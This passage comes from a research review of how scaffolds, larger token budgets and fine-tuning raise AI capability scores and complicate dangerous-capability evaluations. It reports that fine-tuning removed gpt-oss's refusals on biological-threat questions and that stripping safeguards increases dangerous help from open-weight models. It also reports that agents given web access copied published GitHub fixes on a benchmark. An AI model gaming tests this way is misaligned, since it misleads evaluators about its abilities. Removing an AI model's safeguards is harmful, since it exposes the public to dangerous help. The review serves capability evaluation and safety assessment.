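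Starace's study shows that the gap in scores between scaffolds doesn't always shrink as models improve. He ran five models in ReAct, planner-then-executor and planner-actor-rater scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. He had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap did fall, from 25 points for the smallest Claude model to 13 for the middle one and 3 for Claude Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with Opus scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater.

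These figures exclude attempts that a software fault at Anthropic interrupted. If those attempts count as failures, the 28-point gap falls to 14. The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser instead of the search tool, and no text editor. The two planning designs used the same tools and had nearly equal estimated effects on Opus, so the study cannot separate the benefit of planning from that of better tools. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode. With it on, they might have done some of the planning themselves.

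Results on ARC-AGI-3 support the same conclusion. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the benchmark's standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This gap of about 30 points is smaller than the earlier GPT-6 Astra's gap of about 36, but the earlier model's score in the adapted setup already had almost no room to rise.

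Scaffolds can change the cost of a result even more than the score. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In some cases, a scaffold designed for a benchmark matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. The paper estimates that AI progress typically cuts the price of a fixed level of performance tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to about two years of progress.

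That comparison depends on a single general-purpose baseline, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. A better baseline would shrink the saving. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that the specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely, and that they cannot tell from their data whether scaffolds have improved over time. Still, a hundredfold saving could matter more for misuse than a gain of a few points in accuracy.

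### Evidence for small gains

METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 suggests that most of the easy improvement comes from the developer's own training. METR wanted to know how large a safety margin evaluators should add to allow for later enhancements. It assembled 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs, estimates of unknown quantities and questions that required web browsing. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents had stopped improving.

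METR first kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model. In a basic scaffold that could run commands and Python code, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, which had been further trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 30%. The gain was comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffold.

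METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold in stages. It switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. The most elaborate version generated eight possible actions at every step and chose among them with a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. With these changes, the success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Each score was uncertain by about six points either way, so the data are consistent with either no gain or a gain well above eight points.

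Two scaffolds from outside METR, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one. The LangChain version had performed very poorly until METR added its own handling of long outputs and stalled commands. METR concluded that slightly different prompts or software can easily make a model perform worse by accident.

METR called its results inconclusive and expected that there was still substantial room for improvement. Staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so that model's 5% may be too low, which would overstate OpenAI's contribution. On the other hand, METR left many obvious techniques untried and had only limited access for fine-tuning. The tasks were also not specifically dangerous. OpenAI had probably done more to train GPT-4 for ordinary tasks than for harmful ones, so other people might find it easier to make gains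 on harmful tasks.

A newer comparison suggests that even heavily engineered products add little to a sound basic scaffold. In February 2026, METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and that of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To see how much chance affected the results, it recalculated the horizons many times from random samples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget in case it had needed more tokens, but the horizon barely changed. METR thinks that minor fixes to its adapted versions of both products could make them moderately better.

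Vats and Golev found similarly small differences in accuracy. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other scaffolds. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the others. With 50 tasks and one attempt at each, an eight-point difference represents four tasks.

Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task solved. Part of that difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens, which they list as one possible cause. Goose's total for Qwen works out at only about 750 tokens per turn, which is hard to reconcile with a scaffold that resends its history each turn.

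Liu and Han did the most to separate real differences from chance, because they also repeated runs without changing anything. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest issues in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of the issues, the same share as repeating a run unchanged. Switching models changed 26%. On the larger set of issues, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, even though one sends the model about 20 times as much introductory text.

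Their repeats also show how easily a false finding can arise. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, one trailed another by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant within that run. No difference was significant when the two runs were combined. A team that had done only the second run could have published the 3.4-point gap as an effect of the scaffold.

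Scaffolds may also change how safely a model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models on bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On average, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Map-reduce splits a question among several calls to the model, and it usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it did so. Those calls therefore answered an open-ended question, and another call turned their answers into a final choice.

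Much of the apparent effect on safety could therefore come from changes in how the question was presented. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions moved scores by about 5 to 20 points without any scaffold. In a separate experiment that kept the format fixed, a scaffold that included the full question in every model call barely changed the results. The effects also varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These experiments did not test whether a scaffold gives a model dangerous skills.

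### Why the results differ

The table collects comparisons in which the model stayed the same and the scaffold changed.

| Model | Test | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | METR's 195 tasks | 30% (basic) | 38% (METR's best) | METR |
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | Brand and Denain |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | About 33% (simple loop) | 62.2% (best public scaffold) | Pimpale and colleagues |
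| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% (standard) | 70.2% (custom) | Brand and Denain |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) | Brand and Denain |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench | 42% (CORE-Agent) | 78% (Claude Code) | *CORE-Bench is solved* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, harder questions | 56% (ReAct) | 84% (planner-actor-rater) | Starace |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50 command-line tasks | 38% (Goose) | 46% (OpenCode, OpenHands) | Vats and Golev |
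| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified issues | 81% (Claude Code) | 84% (OpenCode) | Liu and Han |

Much of the disagreement comes from how well the baseline scaffold performed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high in Claude Code as in CORE-Agent, but its time horizon in Claude Code was about the same as in METR's ReAct scaffold. The tasks also differed. ReAct already worked well with the model, whereas CORE-Agent seems to have held it back, so the large gain over CORE-Agent is compatible with the lack of gain over ReAct.

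Sometimes a score is lower mainly because a team connected the scaffold to the test poorly. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The interface used to send requests to the model can also matter. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. In METR's terms, most of these are spurious failures, which are easy to fix once someone finds the fault.

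Other apparent gains have nothing to do with skill. When Liu and Han first gave agents web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the internet. A scaffold with web access would have looked much better on that test because its agents could copy the fix. Comparisons can also understate what scaffolds add to unfamiliar work, because a model that saw an issue's solution in training may succeed in any scaffold. Recent comparisons on SWE-bench Verified could have this problem. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, explaining in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it was increasingly contaminated.

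How much a scaffold helps also depends on the difficulty of the task. In the earlier 20-step example, a scaffold that reduced errors from 5% to 2% of steps raised the success rate from 36% to 67%. A better model might make errors on only 1% of steps without the scaffold. If the scaffold again removes three-fifths of the errors, the success rate on the same task rises only from 82% to 92%, but on a 200-step task it rises from 13% to 45%. This is a simplification, but it fits Starace's finding that the gap shrank for better models on easy questions and stayed large on hard ones. A small gain on tasks a model already does well is therefore poor evidence of how much the scaffold would help on harder tasks.

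Scores also depend on how much effort people have put into raising them, especially for security tasks. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for simple scaffolds and the best public ones. For January 2026, they forecast scores of 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, but 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. They think the gap is smaller on Cybench probably because far fewer people had worked on raising its scores. If so, the smaller gap is weak evidence of how much room for improvement remains. Vats and Golev used too few security tasks to help answer this, with each scaffold succeeding once or twice in twelve attempts.

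### The fit between models and scaffolds

No single scaffold is best for every model. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode did worst with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest issues. On the larger set of issues, the two scaffolds were less than two points apart. Gundlach and colleagues also found mixed results on GAIA, where moving from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their relative positions when the scaffold changed.

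The CORE-Bench results show how a mismatch between model and scaffold can mislead a tester. In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% while the older Opus 4.1 scored 51%, so a tester who used only that scaffold would have concluded that the newer model was less capable. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 78%, while Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower than it had in CORE-Agent. The leaderboard's team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one.

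Training can tie a model to a scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) in which models fine-tuned on records of work in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. The original models varied far less between scaffolds. A developer that trains a model inside its own product can therefore create a match between model and scaffold that outsiders will struggle to reproduce. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 models scored higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a scaffold with only a command line.

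But a model does not always perform best in its own developer's scaffold. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code through Anthropic's own interface, the arrangement most likely to favour it. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest issues in each of three runs, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about two points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

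If a model and its scaffold were closely matched on release day, outsiders would have less to discover later, provided that evaluators had tested the model in that scaffold. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do, and a standard scaffold only to compare models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that trying several scaffolds and taking the best score would give a better estimate of a model's limits.

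### Old models in newer scaffolds

Most of these comparisons use scaffolds from the same period. There is much less evidence about how a single model's performance differs between older and newer scaffolds.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its SWE-bench Verified tests and reran key models. The models' scores improved significantly, although their weights were the same. The upgrade changed the scaffold, the computing environment and the token limits together, so nobody can tell how much the scaffold contributed. Epoch AI had earlier found that changing the scaffold alone could move scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model.

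Direct comparisons between versions of one scaffold have found much smaller effects. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest issues with a year-old release of Claude Code, and the result was within one task of the current version's. Removing the file-editing tools or the command line also changed the result by no more than one task. They also cite *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model. The score did not improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled.

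The evidence suggests that the large gains come from replacing a poor or badly matched scaffold with a competent one, and that further refinement adds little on familiar coding tasks. A low score is therefore better evidence of a real limit when several teams have tuned the scaffold to the model than when the model ran in a bare loop. Low scores are weaker evidence on tasks where few people have tried to improve performance, because a competent scaffold may not exist yet. A year of updates to one product also cannot show how much a new kind of scaffold would help.

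## Larger computing budgets at run time

Every test of an agent has a stopping point, usually a limit on tokens, steps, time or money. Raising the limit, which researchers call test-time scaling, can turn a failure into a success with the same weights, prompt and scaffold. This is the easiest gain for users to get, because they only have to pay for more tokens.

### Long attempts and repeated attempts

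The extra tokens can go into one long attempt. Suppose an agent has to repair a hotel's booking system. It reads the code, decides the fault is in the calendar and rewrites that part, but the tests still fail. If the budget runs out there, the tester records a failure. With ten times the budget, the agent can read the error message, undo its change, look at the database instead and run the tests again.

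The same tokens can also be split among many short attempts that each start from scratch. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, 25 attempts give a 72% chance. This estimate is often too high. A 5% score on a benchmark could mean that the model solves each task one time in twenty, or that it always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case repetition adds nothing. Real models fall in between. On tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the others.

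Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the attempts. This is easy when a program passes its tests or an exploit gives access to a server. METR's (2026) review of capability measurement cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. But when answers couldn't be checked automatically, the usual methods of choosing one stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

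In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured when an agent does better by starting again than by continuing. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems with scored submissions, such as speeding up a program. They compared the agents' progress with what restarts alone would achieve. Among n + m independent attempts of the same kind, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of the other m with odds of n to m. Using ten times as many tokens on restarts therefore gives ten-to-one odds of beating the smaller effort.

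Several agents at first improved faster than they would have by starting afresh, but all of them later improved more slowly, so restarting would have been a better use of the tokens. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat both a single long session and ten short ones. On one programming problem, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

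### Context compaction

Long attempts outgrow the context window, so they rely on context compaction, in which a summary written by the model replaces the earlier steps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, because the smallest window among their models was 200,000. The agent can then continue for as long as the budget allows, but it loses whatever the summary leaves out. For example, if the summary omits a failed password, the agent may try it again.

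Token budgets in this research cover both what the model reads and what it writes, including the history that the scaffold resends with every call. At 130,000 tokens per call, a budget of 10 million tokens therefore allows only about 77 calls.

Compaction doesn't always help. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than METR's usual one. But METR had refined its usual scaffold much more, and could not run the two on exactly the same tasks.

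### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's mid-2026 study of several fields, estimates how many more, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. For each task, it compares the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed with the time a skilled human would need. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task.

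AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It does not specify which quantity has the exponent, but its round figures fit better if human time H grows as a power of the tokens T:

H ∝ T^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

The number of tokens needed therefore grows as H^(1/a). A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if a is 1 and about 2.7 times as many if a is 0.7.

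A limit of 2.5 million tokens is generous for a ten-minute task but too small for many tasks that take people several hours. The results don't distinguish runs that ran out of tokens from runs in which the task was beyond the model's ability. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated cyberattack with 32 milestones that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

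The power law has been tested only on software and cybersecurity, and individual tasks vary widely around it. It also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, which might need far more tokens or be impossible for these models at any budget.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent uses more tokens. The task may be larger, in which case it would also cost more for a person to do. Or the agent may be spending more relative to what a person would cost, which stops making economic sense once the person is cheaper. A test's budget cap can be too low even for the first case. If the cap stops an agent partway through an ordinary amount of work, the failure is poor evidence that the model couldn't have finished.

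### Success rates up to 50 million tokens

Testers can avoid this problem by measuring success at many token budgets and plotting the scores as a capability curve. If the curve is flat by the end, one score at a reasonable budget describes the model well enough. If it is still rising, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

In March 2026, AISI published curves for cybersecurity tasks from a joint study with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, until recently extra budget rarely changed results because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular raised its limit to 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method and compared models from November 2025 with earlier ones.

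The newer models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so those tasks would have seemed beyond the models' ability in a test capped at 10 million. The average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

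Success in AISI's tests rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so the model gains about 5.4 points per doubling. Going from 30% to 50% at the same rate would take another 3.7 doublings, to about 650 million tokens. Although each further point takes more tokens than the last, the rise from 5% to 30% could still cross a threshold for extra safeguards.

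Run-time compute can also substitute for training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much at run time to make up for it. By that estimate, the increase from 2 million to 50 million tokens improves performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. The same analysis found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in models from every period, so the substitution works only up to a point.

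AISI and Irregular ran enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate success rates precisely. They also could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model, although differences between models in the same type of scaffold suggest that the model matters.

### Time horizons at different budgets

The mid-2026 study converts these gains into time horizons. On AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, one recent model had an 80% time horizon of around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours with 50 million. The same increase raised AISI's estimate for the most capable models at the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. The budget grew 20-fold and the horizons six- to sevenfold, so each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by 50% to 60% on average.

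A developer might, for example, promise extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above eight hours on such tasks. The best models would be well below that limit with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one. These horizons apply only to short, self-contained hacking exercises, so they don't indicate how long a model could work on other tasks.

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the newest models gained most from the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that, at 2.5 million tokens, horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate also held for the past year's models, a trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months.

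Anyone who extrapolates from tests with a small budget could therefore underestimate both what today's models can do and how soon later models will reach a dangerous level.

### How falling token prices make a result out of date

A score of 5% at 2 million tokens remains accurate for that budget, however old the test is. But people often read such a score as what the model can do for a modest sum, and that changes with the price of tokens. If the price falls by four-fifths, the money that paid for 2 million tokens now pays for 10 million. That is 2.3 doublings, which would raise success from 5% to about 17% on AISI's illustrative curve, without any change to the model's weights.

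A particular model can become cheaper to run because its provider cuts prices or, for an open-weight model, because the hardware and software for running it improve. The steep annual price falls mentioned earlier come largely from newer, cheaper models, so the price of an old model's tokens falls more slowly than that.

A single attempt with 50 million tokens costs around $10, so price is already a small obstacle. Cheaper tokens matter more for much larger runs. AISI cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on the benchmark and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. At the highest cost in AISI's March study, just under $60 for 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200. A criminal group could afford that today, but a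 teenager might have to wait for prices to fall.

The cost of run-time computing becomes a constraint for evaluators sooner than for attackers, because an attacker may need only one success against one target, while an evaluator has to run many tasks several times each. At $10 an attempt, running a hundred tasks ten times each would cost $10,000 for one model.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable guess at what an attacker with limited money would choose, though one with plenty of money might spend far more.

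### Where extra tokens add little

McFadyen and colleagues, who did the technical work behind much of the mid-2026 study, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows how much the models gained from budgets larger than those published evaluations typically use. Where those typical budgets vary, the table uses the largest as the baseline.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
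|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. AISI states that performance on the same two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the small gains on software tasks, because published tests of those benchmarks often already allow several million tokens and so capture most of that rise. A software score from a test capped at 1 million tokens could still be much too low.

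On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the questions depend on knowledge the model either has or lacks, or because of the scaffold or the grader. However, dividing the budget among ten separate attempts, instead of using it on one long one, raised the share of questions with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. The grader identified the good answers using criteria written by doctors, which a patient choosing among ten answers would not have.

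Extra tokens help more when the agent can find out whether it is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they were not. Someone trying to break into a computer gets this feedback from the computer itself, but someone planning a laboratory experiment may wait weeks for it. A larger token budget alone would therefore probably help less with the experiment.

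METR also found that larger budgets eventually bring only small gains on software tasks. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used up to then, and saw only modest improvement beyond 5 million. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million had a similarly small effect. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that this pattern is typical: agents generally either can do a task more cheaply than a person or cannot do it at all. If so, larger budgets would let agents do relatively few new tasks.

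Other evidence from METR makes that less certain. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post on the joelbkr Substack, METR researchers recall expecting progress on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off quickly because the models seemed clumsy. Single attempts usually did level off, but the best score kept rising as the researchers added more attempts. The tasks let agents see their scores as they work, so a simple scaffold could make the attempts one after another and submit the best. The researchers say it is unclear to METR how far this approach can go.

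Older models generally gain less from a larger budget. In the March study, the models from before November 2025 improved only slightly at the highest budgets, and on FrontierMath the two oldest of the six models McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off first. Newer models did better at large budgets mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently, though they did not always need fewer tokens. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting a budget among separate attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with separate attempts than with one long run.

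A larger budget is a fairly small threat to a 2024 model's old safety results. The threat may be greater for today's models when they are two years old, because they will keep whatever ability they now have to use long runs. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) reports that some models now keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used in training. He thinks this makes dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate. Even the developer may never have seen what such a model does at the budgets its users can later afford.

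## Fine-tuning and updated versions after release

Fine-tuning can bring out skills in a released model that nobody had managed to use. It can also give the model skills it never had, which prompts, scaffolds and larger budgets cannot do. Fine-tuning costs more than writing a new prompt but far less than training a model from scratch.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Suppose a veterinary practice wants a model to write discharge notes in the practice's own style:

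1. The staff collect 500 past cases, each with the vet's record and the note that went home with the owner.
2. The training software shows the model a record and the first words of its note. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
3. The software looks up the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable.
4. It does the same for every token of every note, often going through the whole set several times.

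The penalty for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is 1 bit when p is 50% and 6.6 bits when p is 1%, so training changes the model most where its predictions were worst.

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to score answers, but nobody has to write good answers first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two sources of scores. With human feedback, people compare answers, and a second model learns from their choices how to score new answers. With verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running the model's code against tests.

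In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same problem. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. If every answer fails, the scores are all the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that a million prompts are enough for excellent instruction tuning, and that a few thousand can change a model substantially. Reinforcement learning can work with a few thousand mathematics problems, but it takes a lot of computation because the model has to write many answers to each one. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), each training step used 48 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 answers.

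The developer is in the best position to fine-tune and update a released model, because it has the weights, the original training data and the computers, and it can give every user the new version at once. It can also let customers fine-tune the model through a restricted interface. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the training and hosts the result. The customer never receives the weights, and the developer can reject the data, test the new model or switch it off.

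Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But if one such group publishes its modified weights, other people can download them without repeating the work.

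### Skill, knowledge and willingness

Fine-tuning can draw out a skill the model already had, add a new one, or make the model refuse less often. A higher score alone doesn't show which of these happened. A model that goes from 0% to 60% on a chemistry test may have learned chemistry, learned to give its answers in the expected format, or stopped refusing.

Changes in a model's willingness to answer are the easiest to identify, because a tester can read the answers and count the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it, the model beat an expert baseline of about 20%. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*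 that removing safeguards substantially increases the dangerous help that open-weight models give, and does so more for larger models.

It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning added a skill to a model or brought out one it already had. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) propose an informal test in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, and a prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate like a professional, but not to paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt.

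Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why it matters for safety whether fine-tuning draws out a latent skill or teaches a new one. Drawing out a latent skill may take so little data and computation that someone with few resources could do it. Teaching a new skill takes more information, and the amount is more predictable. Yet a model with a latent skill and a model without it can have the same score before fine-tuning.

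Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model learns from its training data that also helps it with new examples:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

EDL stands for excess description length. The penalty ℓᵢ is the model's penalty on example i just before training on it, and L is the finished model's average penalty on new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing at random on questions with four options, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and training eventually reduces the loss to 0.2 bits for both. The information each model absorbs is its loss above 0.2 bits, added up over the training examples. The first model's loss stays at 2 bits for 5 examples and then drops to 0.2, so it absorbs 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over 5,000 examples with an average loss of 1.1 bits, so it absorbs 5,000 × 0.9 = 4,500 bits. The first model very probably had the skill already.

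Experiments with real models show a similar contrast. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that drawing out a skill a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to draw a skill out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

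Some of these quick gains may come from learning the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as separate from acquiring a capability. The format still matters for a safety assessment if it was the only reason the score was low.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning

Developers have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to produce large gains in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model new ways of reasoning or makes it more reliable at using what it learned in its main training. If it only improves reliability, an evaluator could estimate what later training will bring out by giving the original model many attempts at each task and checking whether any attempt succeeds.

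*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

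The training seems to have concentrated the models on solutions they already favoured. In one run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 very hard problems that an original model had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the original models' success.

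In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) later examined where in the text the improvement arises. They used a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. The original model wrote solutions to 120 competition problems, and wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

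| What produced the solution | Correct on a single attempt | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | None |
| Original model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Original model, with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | All |

A third of the gain came from one opening word, which any user could have added. The rest was harder to get without training. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce it, and the experiment needed the trained model to supply the right token at each point. These few tokens had a disproportionate effect because the original model continued from them, and its solutions became almost twice as long.

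Sun and colleagues found a case that is hard to explain as elicitation. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so no model could have seen solutions during its main training. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because every answer scored zero.

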